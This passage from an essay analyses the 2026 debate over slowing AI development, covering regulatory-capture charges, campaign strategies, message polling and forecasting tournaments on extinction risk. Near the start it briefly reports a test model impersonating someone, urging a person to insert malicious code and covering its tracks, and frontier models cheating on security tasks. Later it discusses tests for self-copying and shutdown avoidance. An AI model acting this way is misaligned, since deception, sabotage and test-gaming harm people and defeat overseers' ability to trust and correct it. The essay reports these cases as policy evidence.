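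Vance thinks the danger may be real but manageable. He said in September that if developers have already built something dangerous, they should build defences against it and give those defences to the companies asking for them, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*.

The comparison with the collider is flawed because physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the collider produces, without destroying it. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence. Omaar was also writing before the incidents of 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model in a British government test took on a false identity, tried to persuade a person to insert malicious code into public software, and covered its tracks when it failed. *We Are Catastrophically Underreacting to Artificial Intelligence*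 (Williams, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute set security tasks for five frontier models, all five tried to cheat.

These cases are strong evidence that loss of control is not pure fantasy. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, and Coxon admits it is very hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone. A sceptic can fairly say that testers are finding faults so that developers can fix them. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, later faults will be harder to find.

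The size of the danger is a factual question, although nobody can measure it directly. People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Some want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, while others want critics to show that it is dangerous before anyone stops its development.

### Rules that protect incumbents

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out rivals. He added that the laboratories' motive was not purely altruistic, because they could face large damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. National Review's editors suspected that Amodei and Altman wanted the government to entrench their companies as something like public utilities. Will Thibeau, a former executive of the software company Palantir,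 warned of a "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see Anthropic's talk of safety as a way to strengthen its market position.

The cost of complying with regulation can favor large companies over start-ups. If a rule costs $50 million a year to follow, a company with tens of billions in revenue will barely notice, but a start-up with $20 million cannot stay in business. Rules might also shield compliant companies from lawsuits.

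Trump, by contrast, objected by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right about the effect, Anthropic and OpenAI would be foolish to seek such rules for profit. Vance said everyone he knew described Amodei as earnest, and he also rejected the charge against him: "It's not about regulatory capture".

Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for wanting no rules but would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. This position is the strongest reply to the charge, because a company's selfish motive is a reason to keep it from writing the rules but doesn't affect whether the danger is real. The details of a rule also determine whom it hurts. Audits that apply only to frontier developers would spare start-ups,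 and a pause would most hurt the companies that earn their money from new models.

Swanson (2026), in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, considers a partnership between government and the big AI companies "the ultimate threat". He directs a technology centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and would rather rely on competition among many developers, including those whose models anyone can download. He and campaigners against the race disagree about which is worse, concentrated power or dangerous technology in many hands.

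### From September to December

Trump came to acknowledge some danger from AI but still opposed regulation. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and in the same speech he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Vance had asked in September for rules that would address the risks and keep the country ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). On 1 December Vance told students that superintelligence would be "just fine" as long as people controlled it, The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* reports. He and Amodei disagree about whether people can control it.

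The administration prefers voluntary commitments. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on auditing and internal controls. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

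Johnson's party lost both houses of Congress in November. According to Wiblin, who supports strong rules, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. AP reports that some Republicans have already backed proposals to slow AI down.

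### Evidence that could change these positions

People who fear a Chinese victory could watch how Chinese models perform as the United States tightens its controls on chips and distillation. If those models fall from seven months behind towards thirteen, the United States will have more room to slow down safely. If they keep up without American help, the fear will be better founded. Neither result will persuade someone who thinks that any loss of the lead is too dangerous.

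People who think restraint only changes who leads the race would have to take notice if Beijing admitted inspectors or a Chinese company delayed a strong model over safety. Campaigners in Washington cannot supply that evidence, but they can do more to address worries about the harm waiting could do. They could show that the medical benefits come mostly from existing models, or that researchers used an earlier delay to fix a serious fault. Altman also values "people having the agency" to use the technology, and medical statistics cannot measure how much that freedom is worth.

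It would help to agree on a test in advance with people who doubt the danger, as Omaar's institute would. A sceptic might concede, for example, that a model which copied itself to outside computers and resisted removal for a week would be alarming. Believers should also name results that would lower their own estimates of the danger. Trump, who has talked of a hoax, seems unlikely to agree to such a test, but in June his administration banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Evidence that a model can hack may therefore persuade officials who are unmoved by estimates of the probability of extinction.

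People who suspect the incumbents' motives could be persuaded if those companies supported rules that cost them more than their rivals, such as full liability for damage or an exemption for small developers. Swanson would probably still object, because even sincere companies can gain too much power alongside a government, so campaigners would have to change the proposal to persuade him.

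## Competing ways to persuade, and how they might backfire

People who want to slow or stop the race disagree about how to persuade those who could do so. Some warn of extinction and openly call for a prohibition. Others ask for smaller measures and hope that officials will trust them enough to consider larger ones later. A third group prefers to show officials what AI models do, while activists try to make racing harm a company's reputation or a politician's career.

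### Stating the danger outright

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation, briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to support binding rules. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign, writes in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* that a campaigner has to get a lawmaker's attention, inform them, persuade them to care and find something they can do. He thinks persuasion is the easiest part, because lawmakers already want to stay alive. Most of those he meets have never heard of superintelligence or the warnings about it. He points to the 112 British lawmakers who backed the campaign in just over a year.

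One reader objected that information may be enough to persuade lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they will not stop companies from earning large sums unless they share the worldview behind the request. Alfour replied that he wants to have politicians take a series of public actions, each harder than the last. This plan will not answer the objection until some politicians have taken the harder actions.

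Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the race, argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who seem ashamed of their fears teach listeners to find those fears shameful. He describes a dinner where the boldest remark from the worried guests was that AI might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The elected official at the table replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

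Soares also cites the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked about seven national security professionals for comments. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one had no time. But most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and those are the people campaigners most need. Some officials praised the book in private, which suggests that bluntness can change a politician's beliefs without changing their public statements.

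Soares, in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, warns against talking about milder problems instead of extinction. Listeners notice when someone argues for a concern that isn't their main one, and conclude that the speaker is confused or hiding something. Laws against a milder problem, such as deepfakes, also wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. And there may be too little time to introduce people to the subject gradually, although that reason is less persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years.

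Leahy and Gabe, two campaigners for a halt, add a moral argument. They think that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, even if every sentence is true. They also think that silence harms other campaigners. If a hundred researchers privately want a halt and only three say so, officials will reasonably treat the three as a fringe.

### Asking for less

The Center for AI Policy asked the US Congress to require private audits of the most advanced models and to create a small federal office that could block a model's release. It wanted the government to be able to impose a pause but did not ask for one. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 406 congressional meetings in less than two years. His staff met with most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for half an hour each time.

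The organisation wanted to become an adviser those offices would call if an AI disaster made them consider strong legislation. Offices also want to know whether a bill can pass, and they often asked what other groups thought of it. The organisation therefore kept in touch with industry, open-source developers and music rights holders, including those who disagreed with it.

Three offices accepted the organisation's changes to their bills, but none of those bills passed. In 2025 Green-Lowe warned that the organisation would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. He was appealing for donations, so he had reason to stress its successes. Even so, his account shows a weakness of this strategy. Good relationships take years to build and may lapse before they are needed.

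Buck Shlegeris, who works on making AI companies safer, argues in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* that modest requests have another advantage, because someone who makes a specific request can see whether people act on it. A company can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and carry on as before, but someone who asks it to run a particular test can see whether it does. Shlegeris thinks radicals are therefore more easily fooled by people who only claim to agree with them, though he admits that moderates have been fooled too. But radicals can also make specific requests. For example, activists have campaigned over testing commitments that they accused Google DeepMind of breaking.

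### Demonstrations and test results

People who distrust campaigners or think extinction by AI belongs in science fiction may still take notice if they watch a model deceive its user. Grace lists compelling demonstrations among the ways to slow AI down. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to show congressional staff the risks on working systems. One congressman, Bill Foster, toured the exhibits for half an hour. Attendance shows that demonstrations can attract attention, but not that they changed anyone's opinion.

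Demonstrations can also give concrete evidence to campaigners who use other methods. ControlAI had sought support for binding rules from Ben Lake, a British member of parliament who signed its statement. A critic of Alfour's essay noticed that Lake later spent much of a speech on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests models for worrying behaviour.

Alfour is less enthusiastic about testing organisations, some of which he thinks let people who fear extinction avoid saying so. He criticises the British government's AI Security Institute for leaving extinction out of a report on trends. Officials could also respond to the same test result in opposite ways. After seeing a model break into a computer network, one might want to restrict such models and another might want to own the best one.

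### Making racing costly

Grace points out that a social norm can restrain people who don't accept the reasons for it. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would seem odd. If enough people condemned dangerous AI work, this could influence which jobs researchers take, what laboratories allow and which laws pass. Some activists want to stigmatise developers directly, reasoning that they can take away an engineer's prestige, though not the salary. Others doubt that stigma would hurt developers whose friends mostly admire AI, and would rather boycott the companies' products.

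Politicians depend more on public opinion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that the technology lobby will get the policies it wants unless voters treat AI as an important issue. In a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

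To find out which warnings might mobilise people, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

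This is limited evidence against leading with extinction when addressing the general public. The method only compares messages, so one theme had to come last even if all six were persuasive. Calling a message compelling also takes less effort than writing to a representative. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues work for an advocacy foundation, a communications agency and a think tank, and they wanted to find messages that would mobilise people.

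The poll did not test whether worry about jobs turns into support for limits on superintelligence. A voter who fears unemployment might be satisfied with retraining grants. The poll therefore doesn't answer Soares's objection to substitute issues, because a popular message can still lead to the wrong law.

### Whether enough people can be convinced

All four strategies would fail if the people who need to be convinced could not be. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected that attempts to slow research through regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Others told her that it was practically impossible to convince AI professors, let alone a large part of humanity.

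Grace replies that societies often hold back valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement. These cases show that restraint doesn't require a treaty or even universal agreement. They are less encouraging for AI, because regulators already had power over vaccine trials and no country feared that a rival would win a cloning race.

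Grace also thinks, though not confidently, that the most stubborn sceptics are concentrated in intellectual circles close to the people who worry about AI. When she talked to drivers, a therapist and a make-up artist, they had little trouble with the idea. But they gave up nothing by agreeing with her, while an executive who agrees may have to give up a product.

Yudkowsky wrote that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both listened and stopped, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace answers that an extra year is worth having because researchers could use it to work on safety, relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can change fast, as it did in February 2020 when the coronavirus spread. Her answer is convincing if people use the first year to gain a second one. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the disaster.

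Amodei's and Altman's calls for a slower pace suggest that heads of AI companies can be convinced. But campaigners still face the problem Yudkowsky raised, that a company might carry on even if others slow down.

### When a modest request hides a belief

The dispute over candour became bitter in 2023, when several companies were considering responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a developer promises to have specified safeguards ready before its models reach specified levels of capability. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who promoted the idea, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could dramatically reduce the risk and make a pause more likely if the safeguards weren't ready in time. He did not see them as a substitute for regulation.

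Leahy and Gabe thought the policies did harm. They complained that Amodei used his company's policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. When they argued for a halt, people told them that most safety experts disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They accused Christiano of the "loudest silence", though he published his views on a pause the same day.

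A reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 without lying, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. This is a good answer to the charge that modest requests are dishonest in themselves. Another reader doubted that most of the silent people shared Leahy and Gabe's view. If campaigners assume everyone who stays silent is a liar, they will mistake honest disagreement for deceit.

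But some omissions matter. Suppose a researcher believes that audits would lower the chance of extinction from 20% to 18%, and tells a senator only that audits make AI safer. The senator may vote for audits and consider the problem solved. She would probably want to know about the remaining 18%, but she doesn't know to ask. Holden Karnofsky avoided this in *We're Not Ready*. He promoted scaling policies, but also wrote that AI capable of transforming the world could come soon and that the world was unprepared. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

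Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 is a harder case. According to a reader of Leahy and Gabe's post, Senator Richard Blumenthal mentioned Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman spoke of causing "significant harm to the world" only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, and he still did not mention extinction. The senators were deciding how to regulate his company, so they needed to know whether he still believed what he had written.

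Moderation can also backfire if it makes a proposal hard to understand. Soares describes SB 1047, a California bill, as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to ask for stronger rules. The legislature passed a weakened version, which the governor vetoed. One of the bill's authors concluded that a slightly milder version might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had taken it for ordinary interference in a growing industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He concedes that both of them could interpret the outcome to fit what they already believed. His friend also cautions that success with blunt language in 2025 would not show that it would have worked in 2023.

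Even the advocates of candour have campaigned on other issues. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, and a critic of Alfour's essay suspected that the campaign's real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and argued that most people find pornography made without consent abhorrent whether or not AI threatens extinction. Campaigning on a secondary issue can thus make people doubt an organisation's motives, whether or not the doubt is justified.

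The two approaches can also help each other. An official who has just heard someone demand a prohibition may find an audit reasonable. Activists call this the radical flank effect. But the same demand could make the official wary of everyone who warns about AI. Some safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) said that extreme views in their movement had put people off, while others regretted supporting the leading companies and so contributing to the race.

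### Warnings that attract builders

Warnings that AI could overpower humanity also imply that it could be extremely powerful, so they might attract the competitors they are meant to deter. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* claims that the writings of AI "doomers" inspired Altman to found OpenAI. Leahy and Gabe note that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have links to the AI safety community.

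The history of the two younger companies is consistent with this worry, because Altman and Amodei both took the danger seriously and still founded companies to build the technology. Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015, the same year he wrote his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity. Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

This doesn't prove that either company exists because of the warnings. Money, ambition and scientific curiosity also draw people to AI, and DeepMind was at work before OpenAI began. Without the warnings, the same founders might have started similar companies that cared less about safety. Founders also have a reason to stress their fears, since protecting humanity is a more flattering motive than getting rich.

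A warning is most likely to backfire when a listener believes in the danger but doubts that restraint is possible. If someone is going to build the technology anyway, it seems better for a careful person to build it first. A warning that emphasises how much power the winner would have encourages this conclusion. MIRI's claim that everyone dies, whoever builds superintelligence, implies that nobody would gain from winning. But a listener who accepts that superintelligence is dangerous, yet thinks a careful builder could survive, has the same reason to race that Altman and Amodei had.

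Critics also accuse campaigners of attracting investors by exaggerating AI's power. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT drew the investment and the resulting boom made more people worry about extinction. This is a good reply for the boom after 2022, but it does not account for the founding of OpenAI, seven years before ChatGPT's release.

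### Organised opposition and party politics

Byrnes feared that a campaign for regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Others described such a campaign as a betrayal of friends in the industry. Grace answers that many researchers fear AI too, and that none of them has a right to endanger the world. She accepts that companies might punish their critics, but thinks people should call this a risk of retaliation, not a breach of friendship. People with no ties to the industry can also campaign.

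Opponents of AI regulation already have money. Trippenbach and colleagues report that several super PACs, American committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. They follow the example of the cryptocurrency industry. It is hard to tell whether talk of extinction provoked this effort, because companies have reason to fight any expensive rule, however its supporters justify it. SB 1047 would have required little and still failed. But a prohibition threatens far more revenue than an audit, so its supporters can probably expect stronger opposition.

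Campaigners can word and design their proposals to reduce party division. Green-Lowe explains that the Center for AI Policy rewrote its model bill in April 2025 to appeal to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. But voters also judge a proposal by its sponsors. Sanders and Casar sit with the Democrats in Congress, so their bill could make prohibition look like a Democratic cause even if its text appealed to both parties.

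Fear can also lead to violence. Transformer attributes one attack to the influence of doomer writings. AI safety groups condemned it, while some members of the public celebrated it. In Transformer's view, the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anxiety and anger into political action. One attack is not enough evidence to tell whether such a coalition would have prevented it. The celebrations came from outside the safety movement, which suggests that hostility to AI companies also has other sources.

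### Attention to present harms

*Big bang, low bar* recounts how the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. They feared that talk of extinction distracts from harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

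Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would not differ in style. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

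The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from the control group's. The adjusted P value, in brackets, indicates how likely such a difference would be by chance alone, allowing for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
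| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points and was not significant after adjustment. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in Study 1 people also became more likely to think AI capable of causing those harms. Participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

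One result does support the critics. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The larger Study 3 did not replicate this. Its figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small fall is possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely.

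Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make ordinary readers stop caring about present harms. But participants could give every danger a ten, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing on AI, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments don't settle the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Comparing records of hearings and grants from before and after the warnings of 2023 would test those effects better than another survey of readers.

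## Whether argument changes expert minds

Campaigners who warn bluntly and those who ask for less both assume that good reasons will change listeners' minds. Researchers have tested this on AI experts and skilled forecasters, using anything from a few minutes of reading to months of organised debate. They mostly measured private beliefs, usually the probability that AI will cause extinction, and seldom asked whether participants wanted to slow AI development.

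### Four months of debate

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, opened the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the rest in fields such as biology and nuclear weapons. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. Finally, participants could read what other groups had written and revise their forecasts once more.

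The organisers rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Their call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction, and they gave prizes for good ones. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and the closest predictions scored highest.

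This method assumes that people who can predict careful people's judgments are probably careful judges themselves, but people can also score well because they know the group whose forecasts they are predicting. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. That may only be because they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

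The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left alive.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
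| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months.

Hadshar collected the arguments from the teams' written summaries. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Worried forecasters answered that an AI would have many methods, such as engineered diseases or attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They expected people to give AI control of critical systems because it would run them more efficiently.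 Both sides could agree on every present-day fact and still disagree about what would happen.

Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and had little fear of embarrassment over forecasts that nobody could check for decades. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried others would be. The lack of movement would be more puzzling if participants were Bayesians, who revise a probability by the right amount with each new piece of evidence, because a Bayesian would count a competent opponent's estimate as evidence.

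Making extreme forecasts only about the distant future is also what one would expect from someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses people. The overestimates are harder to justify, and suggest that worried forecasters misjudged how convincing other people would find their case.

Participants argued in written comment threads, which may also have discouraged them from changing their minds. One recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been taking part for months and discussion was optional. Another had wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind the forecasts.

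Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Among just over 20 experts, the same condition raised the median from 2% to 6%. Convincing every superforecaster that AGI will arrive by 2070 would therefore more than quadruple their median estimate, but only to a sixth of the experts' figure.

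The two sides agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as one from AI, presumably because they considered AI neglected. Advocates may therefore be able to raise money for safety research without winning the argument about extinction, but they probably need to win it to halt a profitable technology, because a halt costs so much more.

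### Eight weeks in search of a crux

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports on a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why so few people had changed their minds. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where their views differ and what evidence would settle the disagreement. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended some of the concerned experts. Others came through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading danger to humanity.

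The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute their revisions to the project's arguments.

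The medians ended about five percentage points closer together, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. To move from the sceptics' final median of 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, a Bayesian sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Eight independent arguments that each doubled the odds would be enough.

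One of four explanations the institute considered for the disagreement was that participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. It found moderate evidence against this, because they had worked for many hours and could summarise each other's arguments well. But the concerned participants began the summary of their own position by saying that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely, and a reader of the results noticed that the sceptics left this out when summarising the same position. If the sceptics had not absorbed this point, the two sides may have understood each other less well than the institute thought.

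Another explanation was that the two groups disagreed about what would happen in the next few years. If so, they should have been able to find good cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. The institute asked for questions that could be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who put little weight on theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations. If years of progress produced no such finding, the concerned group would worry less.

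Even so, by the institute's measure, one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of the median pair's gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

This is partly because people's present estimates already include what they expect to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a concerned expert at 20% would go up to 24% if testers found the dangerous abilities and down to 14% if they did not. Her estimate is consistent with those numbers only if she thinks the finding is 60% likely, so on average she expects the tests to leave it unchanged. A sceptic who thinks the finding is only 10% likely expects the tests to lower the concerned expert's estimate to 15% on average. Each side can therefore expect the evidence to change the other's mind.

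Measuring in percentage points also obscures large relative changes among sceptics. A sceptic who raised his estimate from 0.12% to 1.3% would have multiplied it by more than ten but closed only about 5% of the gap. A government deciding how much to spend on precautions might care a great deal about that change.

The institute found better support for a third explanation, that the groups disagreed about the long run. Both were confident that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability everywhere, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI replacing humans as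 the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

Reasonable disagreements about each step towards a catastrophe can produce very different estimates of the overall risk. If a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in turn, someone who gives each a 67% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, arrives at a 20% risk. Someone who gives each a 19% chance arrives at 0.13%. Persuading this second person to accept 67% for one of the four raises his total only to about 0.46%, so no argument about a single step will bring him near 20%.

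The two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics also found their own estimates for this century worryingly high. These sceptics might support slower development because they saw a substantial chance of serious harm eventually, but they would consider it less urgent than the concerned group would.

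Finally, the institute considered whether the dispute came from deeper differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments than the sceptics did.

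Readers of the results disagreed about what this means. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same, so the difference may have nothing to do with taste. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length. He thought that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good forecasting record, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. He added that the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind, because believing they are saving the world makes people feel very important.

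This is a serious challenge to campaigners, but it depends on how far a record on short-term questions applies to a question about the end of the century. Experts also fail to converge on subjects other than AI. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) report in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. These scholars could often run new studies together, but researchers who disagree about extinction cannot test it by experiment.

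One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. If people treat their peers' opinions as evidence, campaigners might persuade someone more effectively by first convincing a colleague that person respects than by improving the argument.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, which gives a way to check whose judgment deserves more trust. The scores for 38 of its 172 questions appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

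AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and experts 24.6%.

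People who fear AI can fairly point out that the sceptics did worse on the subject in dispute. But the four outcomes all reflect rapid progress in much the same technology, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Fast progress also doesn't show that AI will be hard to control, which was a large part of the two sides' disagreement.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in either group did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

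People's accuracy on these short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views of existential risk. The questions were a crude test of forecasting skill, since many were about unlikely events that did not happen. Still, the result means that neither campaigners nor sceptics can cite forecasting records as a reason for officials to trust the forecasters who agree with them.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

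### An hour of conversation

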